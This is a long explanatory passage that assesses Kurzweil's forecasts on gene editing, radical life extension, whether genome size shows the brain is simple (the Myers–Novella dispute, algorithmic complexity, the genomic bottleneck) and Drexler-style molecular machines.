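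Many people nevertheless call the genome "the genetic code". Lewis, in *In Search of the Human Genetic Code*, blames editors, writers and "even a few prominent scientists" for the confusion, and points out that a codon specifies the same amino acid in a human or a hyacinth. There are a few exceptions, such as TGA, which codes for an amino acid in human mitochondria but means "stop" in the rest of the cell.

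In *The Wrong Version of the Genetic Code* (2007), the biochemist Larry Moran calls confusing the genome with the genetic code a pet peeve. He compares the genome to a telegram and the genetic code to Morse code. Scientists cracked the code in the 1960s, so a sequencing project that claims to have cracked it again has only received another telegram. Moran's example comes from a popular medical book about how our ancestors' struggles with disease left traces in "your genetic code". He doesn't object to what the book means, and the mistake is harmless there because a reader can substitute "genome" without losing anything.

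### Keller's two meanings of "code"

In *Genes, genomes, and codes*, the historian and philosopher of biology Evelyn Fox Keller finds a deeper problem, which is that biologists have confused two meanings of "code" for decades. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, meant a code like Morse, a rule for turning one kind of text into another. In 1944, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had used "code-script" to mean a plan for the whole organism, from which an all-seeing mind could tell whether an egg would grow into a hen, a fly, a maize plant or a woman. He could not explain how such a script would work, and he admitted that the term was too narrow because the chromosomes also help to carry out the plan.

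Researchers completed Crick's table in 1966. Because both ideas were called "code", it became easy to believe that they had explained Schrödinger's script as well. Keller responds that biology still has no adequate account of how a collection of proteins becomes an organism.

She also thinks that loose wording affected research. Biologists tended to equate the genome with its protein-coding genes, which make up only 1 or 2 per cent of it, and many dismissed the rest as junk. Medical geneticists treated variants in the rest mainly as markers of a faulty gene nearby. But some of this DNA controls when, where and how strongly genes act. Biologists still disagree about how much of the non-coding DNA does anything useful, and Moran argued in a 2023 book that about 90 per cent of the human genome is junk. Nobody has a short table that translates the controlling sequences the way the genetic code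 translates codons.

The slip does real damage when it supports an argument like this:

1. Scientists have cracked the genetic code.
2. The genetic code is the program that builds and runs the body.
3. So scientists can read the program and will soon be able to rewrite it.

The first line is true of the 64-entry table. The second is at best a claim about the genome, so the third doesn't follow.

Kurzweil avoids this slip in *Reprogramming Biology*, where he calls genes programs but never calls the genome the genetic code. His remark that the brain's "design is in the genome", which Scientific American quotes, comes closer to Schrödinger's idea. By 2011 he had also rejected the crude version of the argument. In *The new era of health + medicine* (2011), he described sequencing as the start of "another even more daunting process, which is to understand it". He compared genes to lines of code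 in a program, which usually can't be matched one to one with properties of the result.

So critics can't fairly accuse him of thinking that reading a genome is enough to understand the body. His claim about the pace of progress is weaker. He writes that knowledge of biological processes is also growing exponentially, but his figures are for the amount and price of sequence data. The amount of data could double every year while understanding grew slowly.

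### From genes to traits

A contributor with a background in genetics made this objection in HuffPost's *Hogwash About the Singularity Is Here*. Sequencing had improved very rapidly for two decades, but predicting a person's traits from DNA had improved only modestly, since most traits depend on many genes and on the environment. With 20,000 genes, there are about 200 million possible pairs and more than a trillion possible groups of three. Most of these combinations probably don't matter, but researchers have to find out which ones do, and in fruit flies that can depend on the rest of the genome.

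Experiments on mice show the same difficulty. *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century* (Bradley, 2007), a review of a book on radical human enhancement, reports that mice often show no visible defect when researchers disable a gene they believe to be vital, perhaps because other genes take over. In other cases, disabling a gene with one known function causes seemingly unrelated changes. Bradley, a biologist, thought that comparing the genome to a computer program encouraged people to expect cures too quickly, because the comparison presents DNA as controlling proteins, cells and their surroundings.

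He concluded that, with a few exceptions, changing one or a few genes was not a safe or realistic way to cure disease in the foreseeable future. That was too pessimistic, because the exceptions have become an important branch of medicine, which includes some of Kurzweil's examples from 2006.

### How Kurzweil's examples turned out

Kurzweil's first example was RNA interference, which silences a gene by destroying the RNA copies that the cell makes of it. It was a good choice, because American regulators approved the first such drug in 2018 and have approved several more, including one that lowers cholesterol with two injections a year. These drugs act mainly on the liver, which readily absorbs them from the blood.

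In Kurzweil's best-known example, researchers at the Joslin Diabetes Center blocked the insulin receptor gene in the fat cells of mice, which then ate a lot, stayed thin and lived almost 20 per cent longer. In 2011 he reported that the researchers were optimistic about doing the same in humans, but fifteen years later the treatment is not available from doctors. A gene therapy from United Therapeutics, a company he advised, cured high blood pressure in the lungs in animals, but it is not available from doctors either.

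The most instructive case is torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by blocking an enzyme. In the longer online version of his article, Kurzweil presented it as part of the new targeted medicine and noted that Pfizer was spending a record $1 billion on the final trials. Five months later, Pfizer stopped the main trial of about 15,000 people because 82 of those taking torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the comparison group. The drug raised HDL as intended, but it also raised blood pressure through an unexpected effect on the adrenal glands.

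In 2011 Kurzweil added the example of a drug that attacks melanomas with a particular mutation, and reported that tumours shrank in 81 per cent of treated patients with that mutation. Regulators approved the drug, vemurafenib, the same year. It gave many people extra months of life, but in most patients the tumour started growing again within a year because cancer cells bypassed the blocked protein. The body is a poor match for a program that stays fixed once someone has corrected a line, because the body can reroute its own signals.

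### Correcting one letter in a patient

The best recent evidence for Kurzweil's picture is the treatment of a baby known as KJ. He had CPS1 deficiency, a disease in which the liver cannot dispose of ammonia and which kills about half of affected babies in early infancy. *CRISPRing through time* reports that he inherited a different faulty copy of the *CPS1* gene from each parent. In his father's copy, a T had replaced the C at the start of the 335th codon. This changed a codon for glutamine (CAA or CAG) into a stop codon (TAA or TAG), so KJ's cells stopped building the protein from that copy after 334 of its 1,500 amino acids.

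Doctors in Philadelphia used a base editor, a molecular tool that chemically changes one DNA letter without cutting through both strands. A short piece of guide RNA leads it to the right place. In DNA, A pairs with T and C pairs with G. The mutation had replaced a C with a T, so the opposite strand had an A where it should have had a G. The editor converted that A into a G, and the cell could then restore the C on the other strand. Fatty particles carried the instructions for making the editor through the blood to the liver.

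KJ received the first infusion in February 2025. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, report that within seven weeks he could eat more protein and needed only half the starting dose of his ammonia-lowering medicine. They stress that these results come from one patient with a short follow-up. A year after the first infusion, he was walking and talking, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026).

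The treatment used the genetic code without changing it. It also required surprisingly little knowledge of how a genome builds a child. The doctors knew which DNA letter was wrong and what the error did, and they could reach the liver. They did not have to correct every cell, because the liver can clear enough ammonia when only a fraction of its cells are healthy.

Other treatments are following. Tundra Space's *Study of LNP.UCD.ABE in Patients With Urea Cycle Disorders* describes a trial that will give personalized editors to five children with faults in any of seven related genes. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia has agreed with American regulators to treat all the versions as a single drug, so that each new mutation doesn't need its own approval. In October 2026, the first patient with Wilson's disease, which makes copper build up in the body, received a prime editor, which can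 write a short new sequence into DNA (Delange, *First patient receives prime editing therapy for Wilson's disease*, 2026). A week later, Hannover researchers announced a base-editing treatment for an inherited disorder of the liver and lungs (Medizinische Hochschule Hannover, *First successful gene correction for a metabolic disorder*, 2026).

Gene editing has also had failures. According to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026), a six-year-old girl in Shanghai died of a severe immune reaction in March 2025, days after a treatment meant to correct a mutation that affected the development of her nervous system. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Duchenne-Muskeldystrophie* (November 2026) reported that the first CRISPR therapy in humans for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, had only a limited effect. An approach that works in the liver will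 not necessarily work in tissues that are harder to reach.

Editing could still help many people. In slides for the National Press Foundation (2023), the gene-editing researcher Fyodor Urnov counted about 6,000 diseases with simple patterns of inheritance and estimated that they affect 350 million people. But Kurzweil himself repeated the geneticist Craig Venter's warning that many of these diseases disrupt development, so treatment years later may correct the gene without undoing the damage.

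### Rewriting the genetic code itself

Jason Chin's group at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, has reprogrammed the genetic code itself in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The group exploited synonyms in the codon table, such as the six codons for serine. If researchers replace one serine codon with another throughout the genome, the first falls out of use, but the cell should still make the same proteins.

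In 2019 the group built Syn61, a bacterium whose genes use 61 codons instead of 64. They made more than 18,000 replacements to remove two serine codons and one of the three stop codons. In 2021 they deleted the molecules that read the unused codons. Many viruses could then no longer reproduce in the bacterium, because their genes still contained codons that it could not translate. The researchers could also reassign the freed codons to artificial amino acids, so that the cell built them into proteins. In 2025 they reduced the number of codons to 57 with more than 100,000 replacements, although that strain grows much more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*.

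None of this would make a person younger. The main uses are virus-resistant bacteria for industry and new kinds of drugs and materials. The work also shows that the number of edits is a poor guide to their effect. Chin's group changed a genome in over 100,000 places while trying to keep the organism's proteins the same, whereas changing one letter in some of KJ's liver cells may have saved his life.

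### Traits that depend on many genes

Urnov's slides contrast diseases like sickle-cell anaemia with common ones whose risk is spread across the genome. About 100 variants account for some 40 per cent of the risk of coronary artery disease, and about 250 account for only a quarter of the risk of inflammatory bowel disease. Many more variants influence height; a 2022 study of 5.4 million people found about 12,000.

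An editor that corrects one letter of DNA is poorly suited to such traits. Changing them would take hundreds of edits, and each would have little effect while adding to the risk of a mistake. Many edits would also come too late in adults. For example, editing a growth gene will not lengthen an adult's bones.

But changing a single gene can sometimes shift a trait that depends on many. Switching off *PCSK9* lowers "bad" cholesterol, and with it the risk of heart disease, whatever combination of variants and diet raised it. Li and colleagues describe a base editor that switched off the gene in monkeys with one infusion and kept their cholesterol low for at least eight months. Doctors therefore don't have to reverse every cause of a disease to prevent it. Whether a single change could have a similar effect on ageing is a central question for Kurzweil's date.

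### Trials against ageing

The result closest to success comes from mice with progeria, a rare disease that resembles very rapid ageing. Li and colleagues report that a single dose of a base editor corrected the mutation that causes the disease and substantially extended the animals' lives. But progeria has one genetic cause, while ordinary ageing involves many kinds of damage that build up together, and nobody has found a mutation whose correction stops it.

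Researchers have had more success in slowing ageing in normal mice. Rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, reliably makes them live longer. The evidence in people is limited. In the PEARL trial, 114 adults took low doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The results, published in 2025, showed no significant effect on the trial's main measure, the fat around the internal organs. Women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain. The trial was too small and too short to show whether rapamycin makes people live longer.

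A newer method fits the word "reprogramming" better. Cells carry chemical marks that help to determine which genes are active, and these marks change with age. Researchers have restored a more youthful pattern of marks in the eyes of old mice, and improved their sight, by switching on three genes that are normally active in embryos. In January 2026 Life Biosciences announced that American regulators had cleared the first human trial of this approach, in people with damaged optic nerves. The trial will mainly test whether the treatment is safe in the eye. Even if it goes well, treating a whole body would be much harder, partly because cells that lose too much of their identity can form tumours.

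### What escape velocity requires

An adult's annual risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. To reach escape velocity, medicine has to cancel that increase, so that someone who is 61 next year faces the same risk as someone who is 60 today. Death rates at every adult age would have to fall by a factor of 2^(1/8), or about 8 per cent, each year. Between 2006 and 2024, the age-adjusted American death rate fell by less than 10 per cent in total. Kurzweil's forecast therefore requires almost as much progress every year as the United States made in those eighteen years.

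American life expectancy at birth rose from just under 78 years in 2006 to 79.0 in 2024, a record high that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced in January 2026. That is a gain of less than a month per year, even though the period includes the recovery from the pandemic. Other rich countries have generally done better. The demographers James Oeppen and James Vaupel, whose 2002 paper Kurzweil lists among his references, found that life expectancy in the leading country had risen by about three months a year since 1840. That rise was linear, and escape velocity needs four times that pace. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found that gains in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990.

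Business Today reports Kurzweil's estimate that progress already adds about five months to life expectancy for each year a person lives, which is well above the national figures. Such a gain is also easy to overestimate, because remaining life expectancy never falls by a full year for someone who survives the year. An American man of 78, Kurzweil's age in 2026, loses only about half a year of it by living to 79, even without medical progress, because he has survived a year in which some men his age died.

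Life expectancy figures show no sign of the acceleration that Kurzweil expected by 2021, though they reflect current death rates and so cannot rule out a sudden breakthrough before 2032. He points out that life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800, when it was 37. Much of that gain came from reducing child deaths. In 1800 a third or more of children died before the age of five, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in rich countries today. Extending the lives of 80-year-olds at the same rate cannot repeat that gain.

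### Control without full understanding

Optimists have a good reply to Keller and Bradley, which is that doctors have often prevented or treated illness without understanding how their methods worked. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796, long before anyone had seen a virus, and millions of people took aspirin for decades before researchers knew how it reduces pain. Engineers likewise built capable AI without understanding the brain. Keeping people healthy may not require a complete account of how proteins become an organism.

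AI is also filling in parts of that account. Kurzweil cited AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, on Science Friday. People had worked out about 170,000 shapes, and the program added predictions for 200 million proteins. He said it got them "exactly correct", which is too strong. In its first set of human proteins, only 58 per cent of amino-acid positions had confident predictions, partly because some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. Still, it has largely solved one of the steps from sequence to organism. AlphaGenome, a later DeepMind program, predicts how changes in the controlling DNA affect gene activity, which the codon table leaves out.

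AI has also begun to produce drug candidates. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target for a lung-scarring disease and to design a molecule against that target. In a 2025 trial of the molecule with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. This is promising, but the groups were small and the trial was short.

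Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most careful version of the optimists' case in an October 2024 essay. He expects AI that is better than Nobel prizewinners in most fields to bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He accepts that cells grow at their own speed and that trials take time, so he predicts a tenfold speed-up instead of a hundredfold or thousandfold one. But he thinks most progress comes from a small number of powerful discoveries, such as CRISPR, and that many more top researchers would make such discoveries much more often. The results he considers likely include cures for most genetic diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.

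If such AI arrives in 2027, Amodei's window runs from 2032 to 2037, so Kurzweil's date is just about possible on this view. The argument is strong for genetic diseases, where the target is often known and the main obstacles are delivery, cost and regulation. It is weaker for lifespan. Amodei supports the figure of 150 by noting that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but much of that increase again came from fewer children dying.

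Much then depends on how long the trials take. Kurzweil expects simulated trials to replace human ones. A simulation of torcetrapib would have had to include an effect on the adrenal glands that the drug's designers did not expect, so simulated trials would require the detailed understanding that optimists hope to do without. Amodei argues more convincingly that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. In KJ's case, doctors could see an improvement in a single child within weeks.

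Rare harms don't become easier to detect when a drug works better. Torcetrapib caused about four extra deaths per thousand people, too few to detect in a trial of a hundred. To be reasonably sure that a drug kills fewer than one person in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without the drug killing any of them. The parents of a baby with an even chance of dying can reasonably accept a treatment without that assurance. A healthy 50-year-old who might take an anti-ageing drug for decades has much more to lose, and some of the harms may take years to appear.

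## Whether the size of the genome shows that the brain is simple

In another argument about machine intelligence, Kurzweil reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design and is a fairly small file, so the design must be simple enough for engineers to work out. After he presented this at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, PZ Myers, the biologist who had criticized his milestone chart, accused him of "making up nonsense".

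### From three billion letters to a million lines of code

Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported the calculation for the magazine *Wired*. The table puts each step beside a check.

| Step | Kurzweil's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in one set of chromosomes | 3 billion | 3.055 billion |
| Bits, at two per letter | 6 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Bytes, at eight bits each | About 800 million | 764 million |
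| Bytes after compression | 50 million | About 600 million |
| Bytes for the brain | 25 million | No agreed way to divide the genome |
| Lines of code | 1 million | Allows 25 bytes per line |

The arithmetic is correct up to the figure of 800 million bytes. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues) filled in the last 8 per cent of the sequence and gives its total length as 3.055 billion letters.

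Kurzweil's compression step does not work. He said that lossless compression, which shortens a file without discarding anything, would reduce the genome to 50 million bytes because the genome contains so many repeats. *Data compression for sequencing data* calls a single person's genome almost incompressible. One of the strongest programs it describes makes a genome about five times smaller than a plain text file, which uses eight bits per letter, but only about a fifth smaller than a file that uses two bits per letter. The best-known repeat, Alu, occurs about a million times, but mutations have made the copies differ, and a lossless file has to record every difference.

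Leaving out DNA that does nothing gives a number closer to Kurzweil's. Malmesbury (2025), in *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, estimates that natural selection maintains only about 10 per cent of the human genome. A tenth of 764 million bytes is 76 million. This figure rests on the disputed view that most of the genome is junk, but the argument does not depend on the number being that small, because even the uncompressed genome is tiny compared with a full description of the brain's wiring.

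Assigning half of the genome to the brain is a guess, since most genes work in many parts of the body. According to Ganapati, Terry Sejnowski, who heads a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed with Kurzweil that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain.

Kurzweil had earlier used a smaller figure for the genome's useful information, 23 million bytes, in a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He estimated there that a description of the brain's connections would be a million times larger than the genome. By 2010 he was calling the brain "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears". The journalist John Horgan quoted that line in Scientific American and objected that researchers in neuroscience and genetics had kept finding more complexity over the past decade or two, which had delayed new treatments.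 Like Allen's complexity brake, this is a good reason to expect slow progress in brain research, but it does not refute the calculation, because a short program can produce very complicated results.

### Tools and conditional rules

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers denied that the brain's design is in the genome at all. He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools and "bits of conditional logic", meaning stretches of DNA that make cells respond to their surroundings. A brain forms as billions of cells follow these rules, and what each cell does depends on its history and neighbours. Deriving a brain from a genome would therefore require simulating all of development.

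One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. Researchers found out what it does by changing one protein and measuring the effect on others. Myers said that Kurzweil's method would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes. This is unfair, because Kurzweil expected to save space on repeats, and protein sequences contain few of them. *Hecate* (Szewczyk and Rahmann, 2026) cites a 1999 paper on this point titled "Protein is incompressible". RHEB's 552 DNA letters take up 138 bytes. But Myers's main point still holds, since nobody can tell from those 138 bytes alone what the protein does in a living cell.

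Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete description of the protein's functions. He also listed protein folding as an unsolved first step. AlphaFold 2 largely solved it in 2020, but a protein's shape reveals only part of what it does.

### The wrong date and the right quotation

Ganapati's report said that reverse-engineering the brain might be only a decade away, but Kurzweil had said two decades. *Wired* soon changed the article, and the headline of *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) now includes "Likely by 2030". The new date already appears in *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010), a discussion thread that began on 18 August, but Gizmodo's copy of the article still gives 2020. According to the blog post *Complexity of Intelligence* (2010), the ten-year estimate came from Henry Markram, who led the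 Blue Brain project to simulate brain tissue. The later date also agrees with Kurzweil's reply to Lanier, in which he expected the software for human-level intelligence by around 2030.

The report also made it easy to mistake the calculation for a plan to decode the genome and then write the million lines. Kurzweil replied that he had offered the genome only as a limit on the brain's complexity, to answer people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. He called this an argument from information theory, "which Myers obviously does not understand". He expected researchers to find out how the brain works by studying the brain itself.

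However, Kurzweil himself, not a reporter, wrote the sentence that most annoyed Myers. The blog passage that Horgan quoted includes Kurzweil's statement that the brain's design is in the genome.

### The rejoinder and Novella's assessment

Myers answered in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that the date had never been his concern. He objected that Kurzweil had no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they still needed to know or how fast they were learning. Without those quantities, "exponential growth" cannot be used to predict a date. This is a strong criticism of any forecast that depends on understanding the brain.

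He also denied that a small genome limits the brain's complexity. If a small amount of information starts a process, and later events keep adding more, the initial amount does not limit how complex the result can be. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that Microsoft Word must be simple.

The comparison works for an adult brain, which contains a lifetime of learning, just as a computer contains programs written elsewhere. But Kurzweil limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment. Myers needed to show where that brain's additional information comes from and whether it matters to how the brain works.

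Kurzweil also said that the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complex module about a billion times. The first count is far too high if every module includes a Purkinje cell, the neuron that carries the cerebellar cortex's output, because people have only tens of millions of Purkinje cells. The cerebellum is still very regular. Myers accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons is unique and that the differences between them matter.

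In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella mostly sided with Myers but found him too harsh. Novella agreed with Kurzweil that some information technologies improve exponentially, and he thought computer models of the brain would eventually succeed. But he rejected the idea that a brain exists before it interacts with the environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, depth perception needs both eyes, and the motor system needs to work against gravity. He also argued that each copy of a module has its own pattern of connections, so describing one module and adding "repeat a billion times" does not describe the cortex.

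Novella is right about the finished brain. His point applies less before birth, when the nervous system itself generates some of the activity that shapes the brain. Waves of spontaneous activity in the retina help to wire the visual system before the eyes have seen anything. An engineer also wouldn't have to design experience into an artificial brain, which could get it from a camera. Kurzweil told the conference that even a perfect simulation would be useless without knowledge and training.

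Novella also cited speech recognition as a field where each further gain in accuracy was much harder than the last, but within a decade large neural networks had made it accurate enough for everyday use.

### How a short program can have a long output

A computer program of a few hundred characters can print the first billion digits of π. The digits look random and fill about a gigabyte, but the program contains everything needed to produce them. Mathematicians define the complexity of a piece of data *x* as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) gives the standard formula:

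*K*(*x*) = min{|*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x*}

Here |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits, and *U* is the machine that runs it. A billion digits of π are simple by this measure because a short program can generate them.

The brain's wiring might be simple in the same way. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculated how long a full list of connections would be. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. This is about 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome and more than nine million times Kurzweil's 50 million bytes.

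So the human genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections, though a genome could hold such a list for a very small nervous system. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, note that a complete table of connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* takes at most about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

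But the mismatch alone does not show that the human brain is simple. Short rules might generate the connections, as Kurzweil believes, or many of the connections might depend on chance and experience. Genome size is also a poor guide to an animal's complexity. Zador mentions that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. A large genome can contain a lot of useless DNA, so its size sets at most an upper limit on how much useful information it contains.

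### What the limit leaves out

For a particular brain *B* at a particular moment, a fuller version of the limit is

*K*(*B*) ≤ *G* + *D* + *E* + *R*

where *G* is the information in the genome, *D* describes the cell and the physical processes that turn DNA into a body, *E* is what the brain has absorbed from its environment, and *R* records the chance events of development. Kurzweil's argument works if *G* is the only large item that engineers would have to reproduce.

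*D* is difficult to estimate because the length of a description depends on what the recipient already has, and DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. In the discussion of Malmesbury's essay, one reader doubted that lizard DNA would produce a lizard if somebody put it in a human egg. Szewczyk and Rahmann make the same point about data files. Someone who already has a reference human genome can receive another person's genome as an email attachment, because the two differ by only about 0.6 per cent.

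In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to the compressed layer of a neural network that generates images, with the cells of the embryo as the decoder. Unlike the network, an embryo has to build new decoders as it grows, because each new type of cell reads different parts of the genome. They add that the genome doesn't have to encode physics and chemistry. Proteins fold and membranes stretch without any DNA to describe the forces involved, but a programmer simulating an embryo would have to include those forces.

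This supports Myers if the goal is to simulate a growing brain. It is less of a problem for someone who wants a machine with similar abilities, as *Complexity of Intelligence* argues. Cells make it easy to fold proteins, but there is no obvious reason for them to make intelligence especially easy to produce. If they don't, a program as intelligent as a person should need no more information than the genome uses. This conclusion is plausible but not certain, because neurons descend from cells that were already sensing and signalling, so evolution may have started with better components for intelligence than a programming language offers.

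*R* matters much more for copying a particular person's brain than for building a brain that works. Identical twins have almost the same genome, and both can learn to talk even though the detailed wiring of their brains differs. Many of the details in a list of one brain's connections could therefore have been different.

A harder case is a specific connection that an animal needs at birth. Another reader of Malmesbury's essay argued that development cannot create useful design information from nothing. If a builder wants a computer-generated world with a particular 100-bit arrangement in the right place, the builder will have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ starting numbers to find one. Similarly, if undernourished animals need a connection that reduces the heat they produce, and physics does not favour that connection over harmful ones, some part of the genome has to specify it. A small genome therefore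 limits the number of such connections. This is the best form of Kurzweil's argument, and Myers's processor comparison does not answer it.

*E* grows throughout life and can become very large. Similarly, the program that trains a language model can be short while the finished model fills terabytes, with most of that information coming from the training data.

Even if all this added up to only 50 million bytes, engineers would still have to find the right ones. Fifty million bytes are 400 million bits, so *Complexity of Intelligence* counts 2^400,000,000 possible programs, a number with about 120 million digits. Evolution found a working genome by testing what Zador calls "countless quadrillions of individuals" over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers can search far more intelligently, but we can't tell from the length of the program how long their search will take.

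A short program can also be hard to understand. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long very simple computing machines can run before they stop. Six bytes are enough to specify a machine with five internal states and two symbols. Yet mathematicians did not prove until 2024 that, among the machines of this kind that eventually stop, the longest-running one takes 47,176,870 steps. Since machines specified in six bytes can take decades to understand, a size of 50 million bytes is little evidence that the brain will be easy to reverse-engineer.

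### The genomic bottleneck

Zador called the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the "genomic bottleneck". He thinks it is useful because a genome that cannot specify every connection has to encode general wiring rules, which may work better in new situations. As evidence that inherited rules can produce complicated behaviour, he cites deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

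Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can specify a working artificial network. They gave every neuron in a large network a ten-bit label. A small "genomic" network took the labels of two neurons as input and set the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network on a task, fitted the genomic network to the resulting connections, used the genomic network to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

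About 2,000 numbers in the small network generated the 636,010 in the large one for recognizing handwritten digits. Without further training, the large network identified 94 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 98 per cent for an ordinary trained network. With 613 numbers in the small network, the score was 79 per cent. On a video game, performance remained excellent at roughly 3,500-fold compression.

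This is good evidence that short rules can produce useful wiring. However, the digit network's inherited wiring slightly slowed its learning when the researchers switched it to pictures of clothes. The method also copies learned connections back into the "genome", which biological evolution cannot do directly. The compression is far short of the 600,000-fold a human brain would require, although larger networks might compress further. With this labelling scheme, 10¹¹ neurons need only 37 yes-or-no labels each, but nobody knows whether rules based on so few labels could produce a mind.

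More recent experiments support the same conclusion, also on small problems. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained a small network to generate the connections between repeated modules. The task was to determine whether the last *n* digits of a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. As *n* rose, the small network needed almost no extra parameters, whereas training the connections directly required more for every added module. The generated networks were also more robust to random damage when the modules were small.

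*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact artificial genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones, although the two groups also differed in how the researchers set the connection strengths. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) addresses how an animal can keep behaving sensibly while its brain is still growing, a problem that most such models leave out.

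Biologists are also finding some of the rules that real brains use to wire themselves. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code*, studied a type of fruit fly smell neuron that detects a male scent and discourages males from courting each other. By changing the combination of proteins on the neuron's surface, they switched nearly all its connections to a partner that promotes courtship instead. Some of the proteins attract the right partners and others repel the wrong ones. A few surface proteins can thus direct many connections.

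*Constructive connectomics* proposes that nerve fibres growing over longer distances navigate by the family tree of cells. Related cells have similar patterns of gene activity, so these patterns form gradients across the brain that the fibres can follow. By the paper's estimate, a simple list of a mouse brain's connections would take about 10 terabytes, while the family tree arises from cell division and needs no separate map.

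These findings favour Kurzweil's view that compact rules produce much of the wiring. They also fit Myers's description of the genome as tools and conditional rules, because each rule works only when cells meet and respond to one another. The two men disagreed less about biology than their language suggests. Nine years before the dispute, in his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil wrote that the genome specifies processes that start with randomness and then organize themselves.

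### Neural networks built without copying the brain

Zador concluded in 2019 that only a machine structured like a brain could match human capacities, and judged that artificial networks could not come close to a four-year-old's language, reasoning or common sense. Large language models have since outperformed most adults on many such tasks, although their designers did not know how a genome wires a cortex.

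This makes most of the 2010 dispute irrelevant to the date of human-level AI. A few thousand lines of code, with standard software libraries, can define and train a capable language model, which partly confirms Kurzweil's conclusion. *Complexity of Intelligence* had distinguished simulating a brain from matching its abilities, and this turned out to be the distinction that mattered.

But a trained language model also supports Myers and Novella's argument. Almost everything that makes it useful comes from its training text, and nobody could infer its abilities from the length of the training program. The trained model is not simple either, since researchers can read every number in it and still cannot explain most of what it does.

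Language models also need far more experience than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while a leading model trains on many trillions. The likely reason, on Zador's account, is that evolution did part of the child's learning in advance and stored the results in the genome. Language models inherit nothing similar, so AI companies make up for it with data and computing power.

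The dispute still matters to forecasts that involve a particular person's brain. Preserving a mind in a computer requires the memories and habits that distinguish it from other minds. Those depend on connections that experience and chance have shaped, and a small genome does not make these connections any easier to read.

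## Whether molecular machines of Drexler's kind can be built

Kurzweil expected nanobots to read the connections of a living brain from inside its capillaries. He took the idea of such machines mainly from the American engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed using programmable tools to position molecules and so build nanobots and nearly everything else. Nobody has built such a nanobot, but experimenters have taken some first steps, including a few of the most important in 2026.

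### Drexler's proposal

Drexler described his machines for a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis. Their basic operation is mechanosynthesis, in which a tool carries a reactive molecular fragment to a chosen place on a workpiece and presses until a bond forms. When the tool pulls back, the fragment stays on the workpiece if its bond there is stronger than its bond to the tool. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules drift about and react wherever they happen to collide.

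Drexler calculated that a tool could do this about a million times per second, with errors as rare as those of a digital computer. A part a million times smaller has a millionth of the distance to travel, so at the same speed it can repeat its movement a million times as often.

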